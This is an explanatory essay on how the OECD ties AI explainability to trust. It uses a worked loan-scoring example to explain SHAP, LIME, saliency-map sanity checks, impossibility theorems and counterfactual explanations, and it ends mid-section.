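# Explaining AI outputs: why the OECD ties explanation to trust, and how far explanation can go

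## What the OECD asks for and the reasons it gives

Explainability is the ability to explain, in terms people can follow, how an artificial intelligence (AI) system arrived at an output, such as a prediction, a loan decision or a piece of text. People want such explanations because many AI systems use rules that a computer derived from large amounts of data, and these rules can be too complicated for anyone to read. Researchers have developed several kinds of explanation. Some score how much each input mattered, some name a change that would have reversed the decision, and some trace the computation inside the system. Users can also ask a chatbot for its reasons. People disagree about how good these explanations are and whether people need them to trust a system sensibly.

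Much of the vocabulary that governments use on this subject comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum founded in 1961 where 38 member countries compare policies and agree on common standards. Its central text on AI is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. The principles in it are known as the OECD AI Principles. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work, and the OECD's Council adopted the text on 22 May 2019. The Council has revised it twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, and on 3 May 2024 it revised the principles themselves, partly in response to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

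AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first adherents as the 36 countries then in the OECD, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD (2024) counted 46 adherents by December 2023. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had signed up as non-members, and Colombia and Costa Rica had become OECD members. Adding the European Union makes 47, the figure given in the OECD's post on the 2024 update, *Evolving with innovation*.

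The Recommendation does not legally bind these adherents, but it is a political commitment that the OECD expects them to do their best to carry out. Any binding rules come from national law, and they vary by country. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, some rules require a watermark on AI output, some require companies to disclose information unprompted, and some give users a right to ask for it.

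### The four duties, and what changed in 2024

The Recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for governments. Explanation comes under principle 1.3, "Transparency and explainability". It applies to "AI actors", the OECD's term for the people and organisations that play an active part in an AI system's life cycle, including those that only deploy or operate it. A bank that buys a scoring program is therefore an AI actor, and so is the company that built it. Under this principle, AI actors should provide meaningful information for four purposes, three of which the OECD reworded in 2024.

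| Purpose | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Foster a general understanding of AI systems | The same, now including what the systems can and cannot do |
| Awareness | Let people know when they are dealing with AI, including at work | Unchanged |
| Understanding an output | Enable the people affected to understand the outcome | Where feasible and useful, give plain information on the data sources, factors, processes and/or logic behind the output, so that the people affected can understand it |
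| Challenging an output | Enable people whom the outcome harms to challenge it, on the basis of plain information about the factors and the logic | Give people whom the output harms information that enables them to challenge it |

The most important change is in the last two rows, and it is easy to miss because both versions use nearly the same words. The 2019 version of the OECD's *Recommendation* included a plain account of factors and logic in the duty to enable people to challenge an AI system's output. In 2024 the OECD moved that account to the duty to enable people to understand the output, added data sources and processes to it, and qualified it with "where feasible and useful". The duty on challenging outputs now mentions only "information", without specifying what kind.

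The duty to help people challenge a decision has no "where feasible and useful" attached, so a company that cannot explain a decision still owes the person it harmed some information to contest it with. But that information no longer has to include the factors and the logic. A company could argue that a copy of the data it held and the address of an appeals office are enough. The "and/or" loosens the duty to help people understand a decision a little further, since a list of factors with no account of how they combined would seem to satisfy it.

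The 2019 version, like the current one, limits all four duties to information that fits the context and the state of the art. The OECD describes its aim in 2024 as clarifying what AI actors should provide, and does not suggest that it meant to ask for less. Read literally, though, the current text is more specific about what an explanation contains but less firm about when anyone must give one. The OECD also doesn't say whether the company or the person asking judges if an explanation is feasible and useful.

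### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

A small invented example helps to keep the terms apart. Suppose a bank scores loan applications by a fixed rule. Every applicant starts with 80 points. The bank takes off 10 for a low income and 10 for high debt, and a further 20 if the applicant has both. It takes off 5 for a short time in the current job. Write *I*, *D* and *J* for low income, high debt and a short time in the job, each equal to 1 if the mark applies and 0 if it does not. Then:

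score = 80 − 10*I* − 10*D* − 20*ID* − 5*J*

Approval needs 50 points. One applicant has all three marks against her. Her score is 80 − 10 − 10 − 20 − 5 = 35, so the bank refuses the loan.

Transparency concerns what the bank discloses about the system. The rationale in the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* starts with disclosing that AI is in use, with more disclosure when the interaction matters more. It then covers how people developed and trained the system, and how it operates. Transparency in this sense does not generally extend to source code or company datasets, which the OECD says may be trade secrets and may also be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

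Explainability concerns individual results. The OECD defines it as enabling the people affected by an AI system's outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. The applicant has an explanation when she understands how the system arrived at her 35.

A system is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand how it turns inputs into outputs. The OECD does not use the word "interpretability" in Principle 1.3, and others use it loosely. ITI, a technology industry association, treats both explainability and interpretability as parts of transparency in its *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* (2022). It suggests that explainability is more about how a model reached an output and interpretability more about the cause of the decision, but this distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

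It is easy to have one of the three without the others. The bank's rule is about as interpretable as a rule can be, but if the bank keeps it secret and refuses applicants without giving reasons, it provides neither transparency nor explanation. Another bank might be transparent by publishing everything about its system, but this would do little to help the applicant if nobody can follow how the system works.

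### From factors to challenge, and from there to trust

In the OECD's argument, the company gives the person the factors and logic behind an outcome, as far as practicable and in terms she can follow. That information lets her understand the outcome, which in turn lets her challenge it.

The steps look sound in the loan case. Suppose the bank's records still show a debt that the applicant paid off last year. A bare refusal gives her nothing to dispute, but if she knows that high debt counted against her, she can send in the receipt. A list of factors is enough for this kind of challenge, which disputes the facts. She might also object to the rule itself, asking why the bank takes off a further 20 points when low income and high debt occur together. She needs the logic for that, and the 2024 wording, with its "and/or", does not clearly call for it.

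Even when a person understands a decision, a challenge can succeed only if somebody at the bank hears the complaint and has the power to act on it. The OECD covers part of this under its separate accountability principle, where it asks AI actors to keep data, processes and decisions traceable so that they can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries.

The OECD is much less explicit about the link between explanation and trust. The preamble to the Recommendation calls trust "a key enabler of digital transformation" and describes the trustworthiness of AI systems as a key factor in whether people adopt them. The principles set out what trustworthy AI involves, and Principle 1.3 includes explainability, so explanation ought to serve trust. But the rationale for that principle uses the word "trust" only once, in a passage about public discussion of AI and bodies that raise general awareness,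 and does not connect it with explaining a particular decision to a particular person.

A reader can fill the gap in at least two ways. People may be more willing to accept a system's decisions when they can check them and get mistakes corrected. Or companies that expect challenges may take more care and so improve their systems. Only the second would make the system more worthy of trust. The first is about people's attitudes, and an explanation that merely sounds good could have the same effect on them.

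### What the OECD concedes

The OECD acknowledges that making an AI system explainable may reduce its accuracy. A developer may have to cut the number of variables to a set small enough for people to understand, and the smaller set may do worse on a problem with very many interacting variables. The OECD makes this point only for "some types of AI systems", and some researchers dispute that simpler models have to be less accurate.

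The OECD also says that a requirement to explain may harm privacy and security, but it gives no examples. If a bank, for instance, explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with someone who got a loan, it may reveal that other person's finances. If it publishes its exact rule for approving loans, a fraudster learns which entries on the form to falsify. Finally, the OECD concedes that explanation can add complexity and cost, and that the burden may fall disproportionately on small and medium-sized firms.

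From these concessions the OECD concludes that explanation should vary with the context, including how much is at stake. It does not prescribe a format. AI actors "may consider" several kinds of content, and the loan shows how different these are:

- **The main factors.** The applicant had a low income, high debt and a short time in her job.
- **The determinant factors.** Her time in the job drops off the list. Without that mark she would have scored 40, which is still a refusal.
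- **The data, logic or algorithm behind the outcome.** The bank shows her the entries it used, or the whole scoring rule.
- **Why a similar-looking case came out differently.** Her neighbour also has a low income and a new job but does not have high debt, so he scored 65 and got the loan.

All four are true, and each would give her a different idea of what happened. A bank that wanted to seem thorough while revealing little could choose the first, and she might then waste a year waiting to build up more time in her job.

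### How strong the claim is

The OECD's official position on explanation is moderate. Explainability shares one principle with transparency, and that principle is one of five. The other four are inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD calls the five complementary, does not rank them, and wants readers to consider them as a whole. It never states that a system needs explanations to be trustworthy, or that explanations are enough to make it so. The text is not binding, and in it the OECD says only that AI outputs "should" be explained where explanation is feasible and useful.

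*What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a 2025 post by academic contributors on the OECD's website, makes a stronger claim, that "trust is built on understanding". It argues that users who understand a system's logic are more likely to follow its recommendations. It also reports a growing view among researchers, regulators and users that AI cannot become a trusted technology in decision-making without sufficient explainability. A disclaimer states that the opinions are the contributors' own and do not necessarily reflect the OECD's.

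The two positions require different evidence. The official position holds if explanations help some people contest some decisions. The contributors claim that understanding produces trust and is necessary for it, which is a psychological claim that experiments can test. Even if it is true, it supports less than the post implies, because a person who follows a system's recommendations more often is better off only if the recommendations are good. Trust also may not need explanation at all, since people rely on many things they cannot explain.

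But the same contributors think AI may never be perfectly transparent. They compare it with human reasoning, which is also always partly opaque.

### Why learned models are hard to explain

The example so far is a rule that fits on one line. Most of the systems that worry the OECD are nothing like it, and seeing why requires a few basic terms.

A model is a procedure that turns inputs into an output. The bank's rule is a model whose inputs are three yes-or-no facts about the applicant. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it behaves, are the starting 80, the four deductions and the pass mark of 50. A person chose these six numbers, but in machine learning a computer sets the parameters. It repeatedly compares the model's outputs with known answers in a large set of examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors.

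A neural network is a model made of many units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a parameter, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Each unit's calculation is simple, but the network's output depends on all of them at once. A language model learns patterns from text, typically by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Nearly all current language models are neural networks, and a chatbot writes its answers by making these predictions one after another. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, and BLOOM, an open model released by the company Hugging Face in 2022, each have more than 170 billion parameters.

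The OECD's *AI language models* (2023), a survey of the technology and its policy problems, says that even the developers of these models often do not understand how the variables combine to make a prediction. The loan rule has only one combination, the extra 20 points for low income together with high debt, and it already makes the rule harder to describe than a list of deductions. In a neural network, nearly everything depends on combinations. Anyone with a copy of BLOOM can read all its parameters, but none has a meaning like "minus 10 for low income". A model is commonly called a "black box" when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its workings. BLOOM is also a real example of transparency without interpretability, since its makers disclosed a great deal about how they trained it.

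The OECD concludes that because people do not understand how these models work inside, they cannot reliably predict or constrain what the models do. It offers this as an assessment and reports no experiment. The claim clearly has some merit. The loan rule has only eight possible combinations of marks, so the bank can work out every score in advance. With a language model, developers can test only the inputs they think to try, and they have no theory for predicting what the model will do with the rest.

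Still, people can predict what a model will do without understanding it, because a model can behave very regularly on familiar kinds of input, and testing can establish that it does. The OECD's own proposals in the paper tend toward this approach. It wants researchers and companies to develop rigorous quality control and standards, and governments to set minimum requirements when they buy such systems. Those measures could make a black box more dependable without making it easier to explain.

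### What the 2026 guidance adds

The OECD has since turned the principles into advice for companies, in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives the publication date as 19 February 2026. Due diligence here means a cycle of six steps in which a company finds the harm that its business might do, acts on it and reports what it did. The advice on explanation belongs to the third step, preventing and mitigating harm. Like the principles, the guidance is voluntary, and the OECD says companies can choose whichever of its practical examples suit them.

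The passage on explainability mostly repeats the earlier rationale and its concessions, but it adds one reason, which concerns developers more than the people affected. The OECD writes that explainability is considered crucial for learning from a system's failures, though it does not say by whom, and that without it the insights from mistakes are lost. This is too strong, because engineers often fix a fault by trying different inputs and retraining the model, without knowing what went wrong inside it. It is reasonable to say, though, that knowing why a system failed lets engineers fix the cause, when they might otherwise fix only the one case that came to light.

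Under the OECD's guidance, an explanation should cover, where relevant, the type and source of the input data, broadly how the system transforms them, the criteria and rationale for the decision, and the fact that AI was used. The OECD suggests that companies could also document their data sources, code, performance measures and known limitations, where relevant and feasible, and asks them to tailor what they disclose to each audience.

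The OECD goes further for automated decisions, asking companies to set up ways to give clear, accessible and meaningful explanations, especially when a decision may significantly affect someone. The explanations should include the logic, the "main parameters" and the potential outcomes, at a level suited to the average user. This item lacks the qualifier "where feasible and useful", which makes it the firmest request for explanation in these OECD texts, though it appears in the least formal of them.

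It is also hard to carry out as written. A neural network with billions of parameters has no main parameters in the technical sense of the word, so the OECD presumably means the main factors. Identifying those takes some work even for the bank's six-number rule. The applicant lost 45 points, 20 of them because she had both a low income and high debt, and the OECD gives no method for dividing those 20 between the two.

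## Scores that say which inputs mattered

An attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. The bank took off 5 points for the refused loan applicant's short time in her job, so that input gets −5. The joint 20 points for low income and high debt are harder to attribute, because several defensible methods give different numbers.

The two best-known attribution methods are SHAP and LIME. In their general form, both require only running the model on altered inputs and recording the outputs, so they work on a black box. A bank could apply them in the same way to its one-line rule and to a neural network.

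### Shapley values

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way for people who earn something together to share it. Several researchers had already tried it on models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the attempts into one framework and named it SHAP ("SHapley Additive exPlanations"). The inputs take the place of the people, and the output takes the place of the earnings. The calculation has three steps:

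1. Choose a baseline, meaning a case to compare with, and start with every input at its baseline value.
2. Switch the inputs one at a time to the applicant's own values, and record how much each switch changes the output.
3. Do this in every possible order, and average the changes for each input.

As a formula, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

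Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that excludes *i*. The set *S* contains *s* inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the output when those inputs have the applicant's values and the rest stay at the baseline. The second bracket is the change in output when *i* also switches from the baseline to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

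The baseline is an applicant with no marks, who scores 80. The three inputs can be added in six orders. In three of them, low income comes before high debt and lowers the score by 10 points. In the other three, high debt comes first, so low income lowers the score by 10 points plus the joint 20. Low income's average effect is −20. Debt gets −20 by the same reasoning, and the job gets −5 in every order. The method thus splits the joint 20 points evenly between income and debt.

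The three numbers add up to −45, exactly the gap between her 35 and the baseline's 80. Researchers call this property completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of separate effects, only Shapley values have completeness and two other properties: a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes in a way that increases that input's effect. This proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal.

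The drawback is the amount of computation. Three inputs have only 8 on-off combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

### The choice of baseline

The Shapley values change if we compare the same applicant, under the same scoring rule, with someone whose only mark is high debt and who scores 70. Switching on debt now changes nothing, because it is already on in the baseline. Low income lowers the score by 30 points in every order. The values become −30 for income, 0 for debt and −5 for the job, which add up to −35, matching the new gap of 35 points.

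The uniqueness proof therefore applies only after somebody has decided what "off" means. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that the versions in use give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That judgment seems too harsh, since the proof still holds for any one fixed baseline, and they propose a version with its own uniqueness proof. But a bank that advertises its explanations as the only mathematically correct ones would mislead its customers.

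Many SHAP programs use more than one case as the baseline, filling in the "off" inputs from other people's records and averaging the results. The two main ways of doing this differ when inputs are correlated. Suppose the bank also records postcodes, which its rule ignores, and people in the applicant's postcode tend to have low incomes. The marginal version draws the missing values from all the records, so the postcode gets exactly 0. The conditional version draws them from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already switched on. Switching on her postcode then lowers the expected score, so the postcode gets a negative number.

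*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), which Lundberg and Lee wrote with Hugh Chen and Ian Covert, shows the same effect in a simple linear model. An input that the model does not use gets as much conditional credit as a correlated input that it does use. They concede that this "can feel unnatural". The applicant could fairly complain if the bank blamed a postcode that its rule did not use, although an investigator looking for hidden discrimination might want to know about the correlation. Someone who reports using "SHAP" may have used either version. Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional averages in 2017, then suggested assuming that inputs are independent to make the calculation practical.

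The usual tests may not identify the right baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) applies Shapley values to neural networks that solve physics equations. On a model of fluid flow, it compares a baseline of zeros with one of average values. The two did about equally well on a standard measure of faithfulness but produced very different attributions for the same case. The paper recommends choosing a baseline case by case, partly on physical grounds, such as whether a material could have zero density.

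### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near any one case. LIME works like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, each with some of its inputs removed, and run the model on them.
2. Weight the copies so that those closest to the original count most.
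3. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, usually a sum with one coefficient for each input. The coefficients are the attributions.

The simple formula is a surrogate model, which means a simpler model that imitates a complex one and serves to explain it.

The applicant's closest copies are those with a single mark removed. She would score 65 without the low income, 65 without the high debt and 40 without the short time in the job. Only one formula of this kind fits these three scores and her own 35:

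100 − 30*I* − 30*D* − 5*J*

The attributions are now −30, −30 and −5. The formula counts the joint 20 points twice, so it predicts 100 for an applicant with no marks, when the true score is 80. Ribeiro and colleagues aim for accuracy near the case and accept errors further away.

How much to favor combinations close to the applicant's is also a choice. With equal weight on all eight combinations of marks, the best fit is 85 − 20*I* − 20*D* − 5*J*, which gives the applicant a score of 40 when her true score is 35. Intermediate weights give coefficients in between. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make a LIME-style fit return exactly the Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. In the loan example, Kernel SHAP makes the formula match both the applicant's score and the score for someone with no marks, and weights the other six combinations equally.

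| Method | Comparison | Income | Debt | Job | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | An applicant with no marks, who scores 80 | −20 | −20 | −5 | How to share out the 45 points between her and a clean applicant |
| Shapley | An applicant with high debt only, who scores 70 | −30 | 0 | −5 | What accounts for the 35 points between her and someone who also has high debt |
| Linear fit | Herself with one mark removed | −30 | −30 | −5 | What each mark costs her while the other two stay |

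All three rows are correct, but the first two would mislead her if she took them as advice. Based on the first row, she would expect paying off her debt to raise her score to only 55, and based on the second, she might conclude that her debt didn't matter. Paying it off would actually raise her score to 65 and get her the loan. A bank that gives her the numbers without the comparison has left out part of the explanation.

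Attributions can still be useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. Its 94% accuracy on new posts hid a flaw that LIME revealed. The program relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

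Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged LIME's limits. It usually explains a picture by removing patches of it, so it cannot explain a model that calls a photo "retro" because the whole picture is brownish. If the model is far from linear even close to the case, a simple formula may not fit, though the user can measure how bad the fit is. They considered LIME fairly robust to random variation in the sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) gives a more cautious assessment, arguing that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in the fitting.

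### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these tools. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. The interviewees cared whether the methods picked the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs, but mostly didn't mind if the scores differed.

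Krishna and colleagues then measured this kind of agreement for LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. The researchers tested the methods on data about criminal defendants and borrowers, news text and photographs. On news text, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

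In a further study, 25 academics and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a prediction about a defendant. When the two explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. Many said they chose a method because it had better theory behind it, was more recent, or gave a result that matched their intuition. The last reason is worrying because people who pick the explanation that fits what they already believe will not learn that the model does something unexpected.

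The paper's headline figure is that 86% of responses described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. The measurements of disagreement are much stronger evidence.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the loan example, the lists conflict because they measure different things, and some of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found must have the same cause. But this defence helps only users who know what each method measures, and participants seldom chose on that basis.

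*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, with the developer controlling the amount of agreement. This could save users some confusion, but agreement doesn't make the shared answer right, since two methods can both leave out what the user needed to know.

It is also unclear how much the choice matters to the people who use the scores. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues tested eight versions of Shapley values that differed only in how they handled "off" inputs. Thirty-seven analysts, some of them fraud professionals, completed 3,735 case reviews, judging whether each case was risky. They saw either no explanation or one of the eight versions, always in the same layout. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate, but three raised the odds of higher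 reported confidence by roughly half. The accuracy estimates are quite imprecise, so a modest gain is possible, but there is no sign of one large enough to justify the extra confidence.

The same study casts doubt on a common way of ranking explanation methods. Researchers often remove the inputs that a method scores as important and check whether the model's prediction becomes less certain. A baseline of zeros did best on this test, yet analysts were more likely to find it confusing than any other version. Technical scores like this may help in debugging, but they are poor predictors of which explanations people will find clear.

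### Do the scores depend on the model at all?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. It is plausible if it seems right to its reader. The difference matters a great deal for saliency maps, which are attributions that highlight the pixels that mattered in a picture. Most people will accept a map that highlights the bird in a photo of a bird, whether or not the map is faithful.

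In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and checks whether the maps change. The second compares a normally trained network's maps with those of a network trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. A map that stays the same in these tests cannot help anyone understand what the network learned.

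Maps made from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even after the researchers had randomised every layer. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual picture. The signs of its scores became scrambled almost at once, but the shape of the bird stayed visible, so a person could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

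Defenders of these methods have made two good replies. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the failures on the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a map may highlight it for both a trained network and a random one and still be right about the trained one. They instead put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on this task, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

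Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test itself has flaws. They proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because noise from one network never resembles noise from another. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its features. When they blurred parts of the picture to see which ones affected the prediction, Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients.

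After these replies, the sanity checks look unreliable for ranking explanation methods. A method can fail them for reasons other than ignoring the model, and can pass by being noisy. The warning about judging maps by eye still holds. Yona and Greenfeld also accept that a useful explanation must depend on the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested only maps from gradient methods, so their results do not directly concern LIME or SHAP.

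### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that predictions based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients can fail completely.

Suppose another bank scores people on income alone. The baseline is someone who earns 20,000 and scores 50, and the applicant earns 50,000 and scores 60. Any complete method must give income +10, because the attributions have to add up to the 10-point gap. In one model, the score rises steadily with income, so earning more would raise her score. In another, the score rises to 70 at an income of 40,000 and then falls, passing 60 at 50,000, so earning more would lower it. The attribution is +10 in both models, so the applicant can't tell from it which one the bank uses.

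The main theorem extends this to any number of inputs. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. Consider someone who sees only the attribution and must decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Their sensitivity is how often they recognise the first behaviour when it is present, and their specificity is how often they recognise the second. In the worst case over all the models that might be in use, the theorem states that

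specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The method is complete and also linear, which here means that when a model simply adds up separate effects, each input gets the number it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients qualify, but LIME does not.
- The input varies continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for inputs with more than a few separate values, but the first bank's yes-or-no marks fall outside it.
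- The baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones made of straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

A worst case over all possible models may not reflect the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. For these two questions, at least on these data sets, SHAP's poor performance is not limited to the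 worst case.

Despite the theorem, SHAP correctly divides the difference between the model's output for a case and its output for the baseline. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and gradients for sufficiently small changes. Above all, users can test a specific question directly by changing the input and running the model again. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, with ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That many runs is practical for a small scoring model, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

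No attribution method is meant to describe everything a model does. Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that no readable explanation could do so for capable systems in complex settings.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a newer theorem about retraining. When two inputs carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, chance events in training may determine which one a model mostly relies on. A company that retrains its model may therefore get an equally good one that relies mostly on the other input. A ranking that is true to each model must then change too, unless it declares a tie. They checked the four-line core proof by computer, and found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed.

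Their solution is to train at least 25 models, average the SHAP values and report a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. This reduced reversals to below 1%. It suits a researcher who wants to know what matters in the data, but it is less useful to a refused applicant, because one particular model refused her and an average over 25 models may not describe it. The theorem concerns an input's overall importance across many cases, so it does not by itself show that the reasons in her refusal letter were due to chance, although Caraker and colleagues suggest they were.

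### Attribution for the words of a prompt

The same ideas apply to language models, with words or passages of the prompt as the inputs. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) adapts LIME's definition with few changes. The goal is to find a simple function that behaves like the model on prompts close to the user's.

*TracLLM* (2025) describes a way to score passages when a model answers from a set of documents. A program repeatedly leaves out random passages and records the probability the model assigns to its original answer. It then fits a linear formula with one coefficient per passage, which serves as that passage's score. A tool called ContextCite does this, weighting every sample equally. In the paper's tests, this approach performed worse than others on long prompts.

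Scoring single words gives finer detail than scoring whole sentences. *TokenShapley* (2025) gives the example of a model that recommends a drug based on a medical database. The user may need to see that the phrases "migraine frequency" and "liver toxicity" both mattered, and crediting one whole sentence could miss one of them. Shapley values for so many words would be very slow to compute, so the method calculates them on a simpler model that compares words with their nearest neighbours. The scores are therefore strictly correct only for the simpler model.

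Text also makes it harder to choose a baseline. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) mentions an empty string as a possible baseline when a model judges whether a text is positive or negative. But a prompt with half its words missing is an unusual input for a chatbot, and the chatbot's response may reveal little about how it handled the full prompt.

Calculating these scores is also harder for a chatbot, because its answer is not a single number like a loan score. Software can use the probability of the exact wording instead, but then it counts a reply that means the same in different words as a change. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) states that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text, and that existing methods need standard answer formats or known correct answers.

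Long answers add another difficulty, because a language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the earlier ones as well as the prompt. Suppose a prompt describes an applicant's income and debt, and the model writes "high risk" and later "refuse". Of the influence on "refuse", 30% comes directly from the word "income" and 70% from the model's own "high risk", which depends entirely on the word "debt". A method that counts only direct influence from the prompt would give income 30% and debt nothing, even though debt accounts for 70% of the influence through "high risk".

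*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) identifies this fault in current methods, which score each step separately and add up only the prompt's direct influence. Its fix, CAGE, records how much each new word depends on every earlier word, including the model's own, and traces that influence back to the prompt along every path. In the example, debt would get its 70%. This matters more for longer answers, because when a model reasons for pages before it answers, its last line may depend almost entirely on its own text. CAGE still needs an ordinary attribution method to score each step, so any errors in those scores carry through to the final result.

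## Showing what would have changed a decision, and contesting it

The refused applicant wants to know what would have got her the loan. Her Shapley values could mislead her about this, but a counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, for example: "If you had not had high debt, we would have approved the loan."

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these explanations in 2017, in a paper on automated decisions and European data protection law. Their counterfactual is the nearest input that gets a different decision, a definition restated by Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. As a formula:

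*x*′ = arg min dist(*x*, *z*), over all *z* with *f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the person's inputs, *f*(*x*) is the decision about her, *z* is any other set of inputs, and dist measures how far apart two sets of inputs are. A program can search for *x*′ by running the model on altered inputs, so the method works on a black box. Most programs use shortcuts that find a close input rather than the closest one.

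Suppose distance is the number of marks that change. Removing either the low income or the high debt brings the applicant to 65 and gets her the loan, while removing the short time in her job leaves her refused at 40. The bank doesn't have to divide the joint 20 points between income and debt, because a counterfactual only describes what the bank would have done. But if the bank mentions only her debt, she does not learn that her income mattered just as much, or that she missed the pass mark by 15 points.

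### Which true counterfactual a person hears

The bank's rule refuses only people who have both a low income and high debt. The applicant would therefore have got the loan without the low income, without the high debt, or without both. Each of these would still be true if her job mark were also removed, so a rule with three inputs gives six true counterfactuals. The formula narrows them to two, but only because of how we chose to measure distance. If a bank measured distance by the usual difficulty of a change, it might always mention debt, even to someone who expects a pay rise next month.

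Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give an example where the choice of counterfactual matters more. An employer's system rejects a man called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. If the employer reports only the smallest change, its explanation is true but hides the fact he most needs. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on any true counterfactual about a feature the employer is not allowed to use, even if it isn't the smallest change, as long as the decision's dependence on that feature is robust enough to justify a review.

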